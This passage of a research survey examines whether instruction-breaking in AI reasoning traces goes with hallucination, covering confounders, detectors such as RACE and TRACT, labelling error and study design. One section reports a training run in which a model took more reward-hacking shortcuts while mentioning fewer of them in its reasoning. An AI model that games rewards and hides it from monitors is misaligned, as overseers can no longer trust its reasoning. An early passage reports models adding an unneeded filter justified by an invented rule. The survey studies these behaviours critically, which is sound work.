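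Removing that presupposition isn't always enough, though. In a version with repeated rounds, where models could only add filters, they had added the unnecessary one in 11 of 60 runs by the fourth round, even though the prompt no longer mentioned failing games. In another version, a program accepted a filter only if the model cited a game with a real violation that the filter would have stopped. None of those 60 runs ended up with the unnecessary filter.

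These results depend heavily on the model. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 runs in which models invented a rule from the chance repetitions, and two of the five models never did so in that test. Wang, Chen and colleagues scored the filters the models chose, not their reasoning traces. The false rule appears in the one-sentence justifications, so it is unclear whether a model invented it while reasoning or only when explaining its choice.

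### Errors about the request and errors about the world

These experiments support a link between hallucination and non-compliance, but only for false statements about the request. When a model alters or invents a condition and then acts on it, the same mistake can be both a hallucination and the reason for the non-compliance. Such a mistake doesn't necessarily cause non-compliance, because the model may correct it or the invented condition may make no difference. None of the experiments tested instructions about how to reason, such as a word limit for the trace, so they support a link only between misstated requests and faulty answers.

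A false statement about the world, such as giving Sydney as the capital of Australia, usually doesn't change what the model takes the request to be, so it needn't break any instruction. A reader can find an invented link by comparing the trace with the prompt, but needs outside knowledge to see that Sydney is the wrong capital. A note that the rules are complete gives a model what it needs to reject an invented rule, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Training a model to restate its instructions accurately might therefore reduce misread problems without making its factual claims more reliable.

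Some researchers already separate conflicts with the context from factual errors. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) has a model find the hallucinated step behind a wrong answer and label it as one or the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that anyone who reports a hallucination should first specify the world the output should match. For an invented link, that world is the graph in the prompt, and for a claim about the capital of Australia, it is the real world.

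A study that counted misread conditions and false facts together could easily mislead. If traces that broke their instructions contained more misread conditions but no more false facts, the combined count would still show more hallucination. A developer might then expect training in instruction following to make the model's factual claims more accurate, which the data would not support.

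## Whether difficulty, length and training explain the association

Even if researchers counted only false and unsupported statements as hallucinations, a confounder such as the difficulty of the questions could make the two failures look linked. Suppose a model writes 100 traces for easy questions and 100 for hard ones:

| Questions | Compliant traces | Compliant traces that hallucinate | Non-compliant traces | Non-compliant traces that hallucinate |
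| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 40 | 4 (10%) | 60 | 6 (10%) |
| Hard | 10 | 5 (50%) | 90 | 45 (50%) |
| All | 50 | 9 (18%) | 150 | 51 (34%) |

At each level of difficulty, compliant and non-compliant traces hallucinate equally often. In the last row, non-compliant traces hallucinate almost twice as often, because most of them come from hard questions. Each pooled rate is an average weighted by the mix of questions, and easy questions account for 80% of the compliant traces but only 40% of the others:

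Compliant: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

Non-compliant: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34%

The mix of easy and hard questions could even hide a harmful effect of following the instruction. If compliance raised the hallucination rate to 15% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, compliant traces would still have a lower pooled rate than non-compliant ones, at 24% against 34%.

The length of the trace and the model's training could have the same effect, provided that they are related to both failures.

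### Harder questions

Models follow fewer instructions on harder questions. MathIF, which Fu and colleagues released in 2025, has problems ranging from school arithmetic to competition maths. Averaged over 23 models, answers followed instructions most often on the school arithmetic, and the gap was especially clear for the AIME competition problems. Kwon and colleagues report a similar pattern for reasoning traces.

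The instructions can add difficulty too. Going from one instruction to two or three lowered the share of fully compliant answers for all 23 models, although the models followed each instruction at least as often as before. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules at once, and by 80 rules none produced a response that followed every rule.

Fu and colleagues argue that models often sacrifice correctness for compliance or the reverse. For four models, responses that were both correct and compliant were rarer than responses that were only correct or only compliant. But low success rates would produce a similar pattern without a trade-off. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed all its instructions in 22% of responses and solved 36% of the problems. If correctness and compliance were unrelated, 8% of its responses would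 be both correct and compliant, 28% only correct and 14% only compliant. If well under 8% were both, that would be evidence of a trade-off, ideally from a comparison among problems of similar difficulty.

### Traces of the same question

The clearest evidence of how much difficulty matters comes from research on factual recall. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 2,000 factual questions 100 times each. Half came from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of realistic questions, and half from EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?". They then checked the traces as follows:

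1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the factual statements from each trace.
2. Further model calls removed statements that repeated the question or gave away the answer.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash, now with web search, checked each remaining statement separately.
4. A trace counted as clean if all its statements were correct and as hallucinated if at least one was false. Traces without facts, or with facts that the checker couldn't settle, dropped out.

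Clean traces led to correct answers much more often:

| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers after clean traces | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| Correct answers after hallucinated traces | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| Slope when comparing traces of the same question | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The first two rows pool all the questions, so hard questions could explain the gap by causing both false recollections and wrong answers. To control for difficulty, Gekhman and colleagues took each question with at least ten clean and ten hallucinated traces and calculated the share of correct answers in each group. They left out questions where both shares were 0% or both were 100%. They then fitted a line to the remaining questions, with the clean share on the horizontal axis and the hallucinated share on the vertical. If hallucination made no difference, the slope should be about 1.

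If the line starts near zero, a slope of 0.84 means that a question answered correctly 50% of the time after clean traces would be answered correctly about 42% of the time after hallucinated ones. The pooled SimpleQA-Verified figures would suggest 32%. Differences between questions therefore seem to explain much of the pooled gap, but not all of it.

The slopes may still overstate the remaining association. With as few as ten traces in a group, the clean share depends partly on chance, and this random error flattens a fitted line even if hallucination has no effect. Another of their calculations avoids this problem by comparing, for each question, the accuracy of all traces that contained facts with the accuracy of those whose facts were all correct. Keeping only the latter raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 58.4% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. These gains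 are small, partly because the larger group already includes the clean traces, but they support the same conclusion.

Comparing traces of the same question doesn't hold everything else fixed. Yu and colleagues point out that the false facts arose naturally, so something else about the trace might explain the wrong answer. For example, confusing two people with the same name may lead a model both to recall false facts and to answer wrongly, without the false facts causing the wrong answer.

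The labels are also uncertain. Gekhman and colleagues checked 20 of them by hand and found no mistakes, but with a sample that small, the error rate could still be as high as about 14%. The prompt told the checker to mark a statement as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so true but obscure statements could have been labeled as hallucinations.

These results link hallucination in the trace to wrong answers. They don't cover instruction following, but researchers could use the same method to study it by comparing compliant and non-compliant traces for the same question.

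### Inserting false statements

Researchers can test the effect of a false statement more directly by inserting one. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took problems that nine open reasoning models had all solved. They cut off each model's trace at one of five points, added a made-up fact and let the same model continue. One made-up fact was that multiplying any two-digit number by 9 gives 10 less than the number with a 5 put in front of it. The model responded, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and went back to the problem.

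The models nearly always recovered, although the smallest recovered less reliably. But von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved, which excluded harder problems, where recovery is probably less likely.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, compared tasks of different difficulty. They changed one step in a correct chain of thought from Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary chat model, and recorded how often the model went on to a wrong answer. It did so in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. However, the arithmetic errors were wrong numbers or operations, while the others were misleading sentences. To separate the type of error from the difficulty of the task, they added the missing combinations:

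| Inserted error | School arithmetic | Harder tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% (multistep arithmetic only) |
| Misleading sentence | 6.5% | 40.9% (all the hard reasoning tasks) |

Both types of error led to wrong answers far more often on the harder tasks. Of the variation that their statistical model explains, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. That split probably understates the effect of the type of error. In the multistep arithmetic problems, misleading sentences led to wrong answers in at most 24.2% of cases, compared with 64.5% for wrong numbers. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed inserted errors less often than Gemma did, and its rate varied less between tasks.

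Models seem to recover less often from their own errors than from inserted ones. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, put arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into traces for school maths problems. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the trace still reached a wrong result. Without an inserted error, only about 7% to 11% of the traces that reached a wrong result led to a right answer. This is likely because an inserted error usually lands in a problem the model can solve, while a model's own errors are concentrated in problems it can't.

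Results also depend on where the false statement appears and on the kind of model. *PHRBench* (2026) put a true or a false statement in the prompt instead of the trace. Across 18 models, accuracy was 7.7 points lower with the false statement, and GPT-5.2's fell from 61.6% to 44.7%. Models may rely more on a statement in a prompt than on one in their own reasoning. Four ordinary chat models in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) corrected fewer than 40% of errors in their reasoning, even when the prompt showed where the error was.

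These experiments show that a false statement can cause a wrong answer, and that the risk grows with difficulty, but none measured whether the trace followed an instruction. When von Recum and colleagues reworded the start of a trace without changing its content, the model expressed less doubt in the rest of the trace, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. An instruction to reason in a confident style might therefore make a model less likely to catch its errors. Difficulty couldn't explain that effect, because it would come from following the instruction.

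### Longer traces

A long trace gives a model more opportunities both to break an instruction and to make a false statement. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of breaking the instruction and, independently, a 1% chance of containing a hallucination. The chance that a trace of n steps complies is 0.98ⁿ, and the chance that it contains no hallucination is 0.99ⁿ:

| Steps | Traces that comply | Traces that hallucinate |
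| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 67% | 18% |
| 200 | 2% | 87% |

Pooling short and long traces would therefore make the two failures correlate even though neither affects the other. Real traces are more complicated because, as Yu and colleagues note, a longer trace also gives the model more opportunity to make corrections.

The evidence that length reduces adherence comes mainly from MathIF, which scores only final answers. Fu and colleagues sorted three models' responses into six groups by trace length and found that compliance fell as traces got longer. But difficulty could also explain this. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's traces became longer on harder maths problems and that wrong answers tended to follow longer traces.

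Fu and colleagues also changed the length of the reasoning directly. Each time a 1.5-billion-parameter model was about to stop reasoning, they made it continue by adding the word "Wait". On the same school arithmetic problems, the share of instructions it followed declined steadily as the number of additions rose from two to eight. Difficulty can't explain that decline, but the result comes from one small model.

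They then trained that model further with reinforcement learning, using different limits on the length of its output:

| Maximum length in training (tokens) | Answers that followed every instruction | Average maths score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 17.14% | 36.13 |
| 1,000 | 19.05% | 28.73 |
| 2,000 | 16.43% | 36.32 |
| 4,000 | 16.91% | 40.03 |
| 8,000 | 14.29% | 39.82 |

Compliance at the shortest and longest limits differed by only 20 answers out of 420, which could be chance, and it didn't fall at every step. The maths score rose much more clearly.

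Distance from the instruction may matter more than length. When Fu and colleagues extended the trace but repeated the instruction at the end, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, while its accuracy fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) also reports that instruction following falls as inputs and answers get longer, and that repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%. Distance better explains failures to follow instructions for the answer than for the trace, because a trace that is supposed to be in capitals can fail at its first word, before length has any effect.

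### Length and hallucination

For length to explain a link, it also has to be related to hallucination. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, suggest one way this could happen, in which later steps return to earlier faulty ones. They examined a model's internal activity with a "reasoning score". A language model processes text through a series of layers, and it is possible to calculate which next word each layer favours. The score for a step k is:

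Rₖ = average of JSD(q_final, q_j) over the tokens in the step and a set of late layers j

Here q_j is the set of next-word probabilities calculated from layer j, q_final is the set from the last layer, and JSD measures the difference between them. A low score means the prediction barely changes in the late layers, which Sun and colleagues interpret as shallow pattern matching. They interpret a very high score as overthinking.

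In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the scores of early steps fluctuated more in hallucinated traces, and later steps attended more to earlier steps with unusually low or high scores. Both patterns appeared in maths, science and questions that require several facts. They fit the idea that early mistakes keep affecting a trace, but they don't prove it, because a step with a low score may be true and a later step can attend to an earlier one without relying on it.

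Trace length alone predicted hallucinations poorly. Sun and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random hallucinated trace as more suspicious than a random truthful one. Guessing gives 0.5. Length scored between 0.52 and 0.60 across two models and three subjects, while a detector based on the reasoning score and related signals scored between 0.65 and 0.80. Length was more useful for choosing among several traces of the same question, but its success rate varied from 28% to 58%. Because length is so weakly related to hallucination, it could create only a weak link between hallucination and adherence, at least in data like these from 2025.

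Newer work suggests that extra length can help. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Repeating the sentence worked better than including it once, so the extra length itself helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. Because the filler contained no claims, this shows only that length needn't harm the answer. Longer real traces may still contain more hallucinations.

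A hallucination may also make a trace longer. After von Recum and colleagues inserted a false fact, eight of the nine models wrote traces 11% to 66% longer on average, not counting the inserted text. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote traces almost five times as long, but it did the same after a correct addition.

This makes it risky to adjust for length automatically, as Kwon and colleagues did with their correlations. If difficulty makes some traces longer, the adjustment may remove part of a misleading association. But a word limit may reduce hallucinations by shortening the trace, and the adjustment would then remove a real effect of the instruction.

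### Different kinds of training

Training can affect both hallucination and instruction following, and it also changes trace length. In *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026), merging models cut one model's average trace from 1,923 to 1,137 tokens, while its summarization score rose from 89.0 to 92.4. According to the paper, this gain should not be attributed to the shorter traces, because merging also changed how well the model had adapted to the task.

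The broadest comparison of training methods and factual accuracy dates from May 2025. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 reasoning models with counterparts that didn't reason, using two sets of factual questions. Some developers had first fine-tuned the model on examples of long reasoning and then used reinforcement learning, while others had used only one of these methods. Fu and colleagues applied the same three approaches to four base models and measured instruction following in the answers:

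| Training | Factual accuracy (Yao and colleagues) | Instruction following (Fu and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Rose for all 4 models on both sets | Fell for all 4 models |
| Reinforcement learning only | Fell in 5 of 6 comparisons | Fell for all 4 models |
| Fine-tuning only | Average fell for all 5 models | Fell for all 4 models |

If these patterns held for the same models, training with both methods would make them more accurate but less compliant, while training with only one would make them less accurate and less compliant. Pooling traces from several models could therefore produce a positive association, a negative one or none, depending on the models chosen.

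However, the factual comparisons change several things at once. The developers used different training data, rewards and amounts of training, and the models used as starting points also differ. Of the four models trained with both methods, Yao and colleagues compared two with chat models and a third, Qwen3-32B, with itself with reasoning turned off. That last comparison measures the effect of reasoning, not of training. For the other two approaches, they used what they list as base models, which haven't yet been trained as chat assistants. They acknowledge that a proper test would need stricter control of the training data and settings.

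Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than hallucination. The accuracy of MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, trained only with reinforcement learning, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on one set of questions, but this study counts a missing answer as wrong. In one example, another model trained the same way repeated a false quotation from a television series until it ran out of space. Yao and colleagues found this kind of repetition in 17.8% of that model's wrong responses on SimpleQA.

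More recent work hasn't settled the matter. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources for evidence that a specific change improves reasoning while making a model less factually reliable. They found no source that held everything else fixed and measured both effects.

The MathIF training experiment is better controlled, since Fu and colleagues started from the same base models and drew on the same collection of maths problems. But fine-tuning used 18,000 traces written by another model, while reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts, so the method and the training text changed together. Most of the losses were also small. For the general 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, reinforcement learning alone reduced the number of fully compliant answers from 42 to 40 out of 420. The large drops were in the general 7-billion-parameter model, which fell from 67 compliant answers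 to 33 with fine-tuning and 44 with reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning included a small extra reward for using the markers around the trace, that model lost only six compliant answers.

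## Measuring both failures in the same trace

To find out whether the two failures occur together, researchers would need to label each trace for both instruction following and hallucination. Instruction following is easy to label when the instruction is about form. ReasonIF's scripts can check thousands of traces for commas or capitals in seconds, and anyone who runs them gets the same result.

Checking whether a trace follows a content instruction takes judgement. Suppose a user gives a model a company report in which revenue rose from £40 million to £50 million, and tells it to use only that report. In its trace, the model writes that the company is based in Leeds, which is true but breaks the instruction because it isn't in the report. It also writes that revenue rose by 20%, which is false because the rise was 25%, but relies only on the report. To label such a trace, someone has to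 divide it into statements, look for support for each one, and decide whether a remark like "a strong year for a firm this size" draws on outside knowledge.

Finding hallucinations takes similar judgement whatever the instruction. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but Yu and colleagues warn that the judge's setup can change how well it agrees with human labels. A judge from the same family as the model it assesses may also share that model's mistakes, in which case their agreement proves little.

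### RACE and the final answer

Many researchers have built automatic detectors instead. One of the best known is RACE, which Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, designed for large reasoning models, and which appeared at a major AI conference in a 2026 version. It starts from a formula for the uncertainty of a trace R and an answer A, given a question Q:

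H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R, A | Q)

The first two terms measure how much the traces and the answers vary when the model tries the question repeatedly. The last measures how closely the two are connected. RACE estimates these quantities as follows:

1. The model answers the question once by always choosing the most probable next token, then several more times with some randomness.
2. A small model, trained for this purpose, condenses each trace to the few steps needed to reach its answer.
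3. A classifier estimates how likely each step of the main trace is to contradict the other traces, with more weight on steps that matter more to the answer.
4. A program groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are.
5. The small model measures how uncertain the sampled answers look when it has the main trace's steps in front of it.
6. A program calculates what share of the names and other entities in the full main trace disappeared when the small model condensed it. A high share suggests speculation.

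RACE adds the four resulting scores with equal weight, and a higher total means a greater risk of hallucination. Comparing traces can reveal problems that comparing answers would miss. In one example, three of four answers from a small DeepSeek model mentioned New York City, but the traces behind them disagreed and contained unsupported claims.

However, RACE predicts only whether the main answer is false. If a trace contains a false statement but reaches the right answer, a high score counts as a false alarm. The condensing step also discards abandoned lines of thought, so a false statement in one of them affects the score only if it mentions an entity that the condensed version leaves out.

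### TRACT and two tests of what detectors measure

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much detectors like RACE depend on the final answer. One test, FORCE, replaces every final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged. The other, REMOVE, deletes the steps that announce the answer. A detector that assesses the reasoning rather than the answer should still work in both tests.

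Zollicoffer and colleagues also built a detector, TRACT, which takes ten traces for the same question and measures only their wording and layout. Its suspicion score rises if the traces contain many self-directed questions, show hedging that increases as they go on, vary in step length, or share little vocabulary. It falls if they contain many colons, which often introduce cases or lists. The researchers describe these as symptoms of unsettled reasoning and say that TRACT is not a proof checker.

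The table shows the average AUC across five models. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Questions | RACE, FORCE | RACE, REMOVE | TRACT, FORCE | TRACT, REMOVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking objects through swaps | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Competition maths | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Cause and effect | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

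Scores vary widely around the averages. On the science questions with Gemma-3-27B, RACE scored 0.24 with the correct answers inserted and 0.59 with the answers removed. A score of 0.24 means RACE usually rated the bad cases as safer than the good ones.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RACE, which uses the spread of the answers as one of its four signals and loses that signal when every answer is the same. TRACT is also stable partly by design, because it ignores the steps that state the answer. On unaltered traces, TRACT's average AUC ranged from 0.59 for Amazon's Nova Pro to 0.78 for Nemotron-30B. These scores are better than chance but far too low to label individual cases reliably.

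TRACT doesn't detect trace hallucinations either. Zollicoffer and colleagues based their labels on whether the model's original answer was right, and kept those labels when they inserted the correct answer. TRACT also gives all ten traces of a question a single score, so it can't identify which traces contain a false statement.

### A detector that uses hidden states

Other detectors use a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent its internal activity as it processes text. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, rely on the idea that a false answer is usually less stable than a true one. Their method, ARS, has four steps:

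1. Take the hidden state at the end of the trace, just before the model starts its answer.
2. Add a small amount of random noise to it, let the model write an answer, and repeat this several times.
3. Record whether each new answer agrees with the original.
4. Train a small add-on network to place the hidden states of agreeing answers close together and those of disagreeing answers far apart.

An ordinary classifier can then use the rearranged hidden states to predict whether a new answer is true, without further sampling. ARS scored 86.64% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) reached 87.32% on the same benchmark by filtering out irrelevant and repetitive steps before applying a detector.

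Both methods predict only whether the final answer is true. ARS would also have trouble detecting a falsehood that a model has learned firmly, since the answer would stay the same despite the noise. Both need access to hidden states, so outsiders can use them only on models with open weights.

### Labels for individual steps

A few newer detectors label the trace itself. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) tries to locate the first wrong step by looking for unusual jumps in the hidden states between consecutive steps. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) judges both each step and the state of the trace so far. Its data cover more than 10,000 traces with over 200,000 steps, of which more than 40,000 are hallucinated. Its accuracy is over 87% for both kinds of judgement.

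That is less impressive than it seems, because about a fifth of the steps are hallucinated, and a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 80% of the time on data with the same mix. Errors also add up when a researcher uses step labels to decide whether a whole trace is clean. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will flag at least one step in 64% of clean traces with 20 steps and 87% of clean traces with 40, so longer traces would appear more likely to contain hallucinations even if they weren't.

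Human labels are the obvious alternative, and Yu and colleagues offer a scheme for recording them. It has five fields:

- U: the trace introduces an unsupported premise.
- I: it makes an invalid inference.
- P: a later step depends on an earlier error.
- C: the final answer contradicts the visible trace.
- A: the system's action, such as releasing an answer without checking it, breaks a policy fixed in advance.

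Each field is 1 if the labeller confirms the failure, 0 if the labeller rules it out, and "unknown" if the evidence is insufficient. In the trace that gives 29 as the remainder of 1024 divided by 33, U is 0, I and P are 1, and C is 0 because the answer matches the faulty working. A is "unknown" because nobody had set a policy.

None of the five fields covers instructions about how to reason. Field A concerns what the system does with its answer, so a study of both failures would need a sixth field to record whether the trace follows such instructions.

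Two people tested the scheme on 334 steps. Their agreement (kappa) was lowest for unsupported premises, which matter most for an instruction like "use only the facts in this passage". They agreed completely on C, but only four traces had that failure.

### How labelling errors distort a link

Random labelling errors make a real link look weaker. If two labellers are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, the correlation between one labeller's marks and the truth is the square root of kappa. When a script records adherence without error, the measured correlation is therefore:

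measured correlation = true correlation × √κ

With Yu and colleagues' kappas, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.24 for unsupported premises (kappa 0.65), 0.26 for invalid inferences (0.73) and 0.28 for reuse (0.86). This loss is tolerable, but it would be larger if the labellers shared a misconception, because they would agree on wrong labels and kappa would overstate their accuracy.

Automatic detectors lose more. If a detector flags a share s of hallucinated traces and a share f of clean ones, it shrinks any true difference between two groups by a factor of s − f. That only holds if its errors are equally common in both groups. If they aren't, it can create a difference where there is none. In both rows below, the detector catches 80% of hallucinated traces:

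| False alarms on clean traces | True rate, compliant | True rate, non-compliant | Flagged, compliant | Flagged, non-compliant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% in both groups | 20% | 30% | 32% | 38% |
| 10% if compliant, 20% if not | 20% | 20% | 24% | 32% |

The false gap in the second row, eight points, is larger than the six points left of the real gap in the first.

Form instructions could easily cause this problem, since they change features that some detectors use. JSON adds colons, which lower TRACT's suspicion score. A required disclaimer gives every compliant trace the same last words, so the traces seem to converge, which also lowers the score. An instruction to write in capitals would raise the score. TRACT treats capitalized words as names and counts a name that recurs from one step to the next as a sign of circular reasoning, so in a trace written in capitals, any word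 repeated this way would count. None of these changes affects how true a trace is. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that detectors working on traces may learn superficial patterns.

### When training changes what the trace admits

Even a perfect labeller can only label what a trace contains, and training can change that. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking. In a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives these results for a small run that wasn't part of any production model:

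- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model was taking more shortcuts and hiding more of them, but someone who searched only the traces would have concluded that it was behaving much better. The 61% is based on a count of words, not shortcuts. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs did, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

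A trace that omits a shortcut may contain no false statement. Training for adherence could hide hallucinations in a similar way if it taught a model to leave doubtful claims out of the trace while still relying on them. Labellers would find fewer hallucinations even though the model was no more reliable, so a study of trained models should also check the answers. The risk is probably smaller when researchers vary only the prompt, because a user's instruction doesn't change the model's weights.

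### A matched test

Yu and colleagues set out what it would take to show that a change to a model improves its reasoning but makes it less factually reliable. Let ΔR be the change in reasoning ability and ΔF the change in factual reliability. The effect exists if:

ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

The margins δ_R and δ_F are the smallest changes that would matter, and researchers must choose them in advance. The statistical uncertainty must be small enough to rule out changes below those margins. Everything else must match, including the questions, the evaluators and, in a training experiment, the starting model. None of the 58 sources reviewed would have met this standard, even without the requirements for margins and uncertainty.

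Their test is about reasoning and factual reliability, not instructions, but the same logic works for adherence. Let ΔT be the change in trace adherence and ΔF the change in the share of traces free of hallucination. If an intervention raises adherence by more than its margin, the three views predict different values of ΔF:

| View | Prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Following instructions reduces hallucination | ΔF > δ_F |
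| Following instructions can cause hallucination | ΔF < −δ_F |
| The two are mostly separate | −δ_F < ΔF < δ_F |

A small study that finds no significant difference hasn't confirmed the third prediction, because the data may also be compatible with a large effect. The results support the prediction only if the whole range of plausible values for the difference falls between the two margins.

Existing experiments each measure only one of the two failures. Yakovleva and colleagues sharply raised trace adherence but didn't label hallucinations, while research on reducing hallucination hasn't measured trace adherence. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where reasoning turns a right answer into a wrong one. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, reasoning corrected Qwen3-8B's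 answer to 11.74% of questions and made a right answer wrong on 7.50%. The paper's training method has the model answer each question both with and without reasoning, and rewards a reasoned answer less if the direct answers did better.

This made Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B more accurate on factual questions and preserved their ability at maths. But the evaluation used factual and mathematical benchmarks and did not test whether the traces followed instructions. The only reward for form was a tiny bonus for opening and closing the trace correctly. The evaluation also measured hallucination by wrong answers rather than by false statements in the trace. Running ReasonIF on the models before and after training would take little effort and would at least show whether instruction following in the trace had changed.

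### A direct study

A study designed for the question could avoid most of these problems. It would use an open-weight model with full traces and go roughly as follows:

1. Choose questions of moderate difficulty, each with a short source passage.
2. Run each question many times under three prompts: one with no instruction about reasoning, one with a form instruction such as writing in capitals, and one with a content instruction such as using only the passage.
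3. Check the form instruction with a script, then convert every trace to ordinary lower-case text.
4. Have people label false and unsupported statements without telling them which prompt produced the trace or whether the answer was right.
5. Have other people label any use of facts from outside the passage.
6. Compare traces of the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

Step 3 matters because labellers could otherwise recognize the instruction from the capitals. A word limit would be a poor form instruction because a short trace can't be disguised. Steps 4 and 5 label hallucinations and broken instructions separately so that the content instruction doesn't link the two by definition. The true remark about Leeds would count as a broken instruction, and the wrong revenue figure as a hallucination. For the comparison with adherence, a statement whose only fault is that it comes from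 outside the passage would have to be left out of the hallucination count.

Comparing traces from prompts with and without the instruction would show the effect of the instruction, and difficulty couldn't explain the result because the questions are the same. Comparing compliant with non-compliant traces under one prompt would show whether traces that break the instruction also hallucinate more, though some other difference between the traces could explain that link. The most likely one is length, so the study should also report hallucinations per statement.

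Such a study needn't be enormous. Suppose the true hallucination rates are 20% and 30%. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level, the number of independent traces in each group must be about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The number rises to almost 1,000 per group if the labels come from a detector that catches 80% of hallucinated traces and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones.

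Low compliance increases the number of traces needed. At ReasonIF's average compliance rate of 15.6%, it would take nearly 1,900 traces to collect 290 compliant ones. Labelling every trace makes the non-compliant group much larger, which reduces the total needed to between 1,000 and 1,200. For a model that complies half the time, as GLM-5.2 did on average in another test, about 580 traces would be enough.

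Low compliance makes it even harder to compare prompts with and without the instruction. If following an instruction cuts the hallucination rate from 30% to 20%, but the model follows it only 15.6% of the time, giving the instruction lowers the overall rate by 1.6 points. Detecting that difference would take more than 13,000 traces per prompt, compared with about 1,250 at 50% compliance.

These figures assume independent traces, but 20 traces of one question aren't independent. If the model has learned a false fact about the topic, most of the 20 will repeat it. Comparing traces within each question removes this shared effect, but a question then contributes to the comparison only if its traces vary in both compliance and hallucination. The researchers would need a pilot run to find out how many questions meet both conditions.
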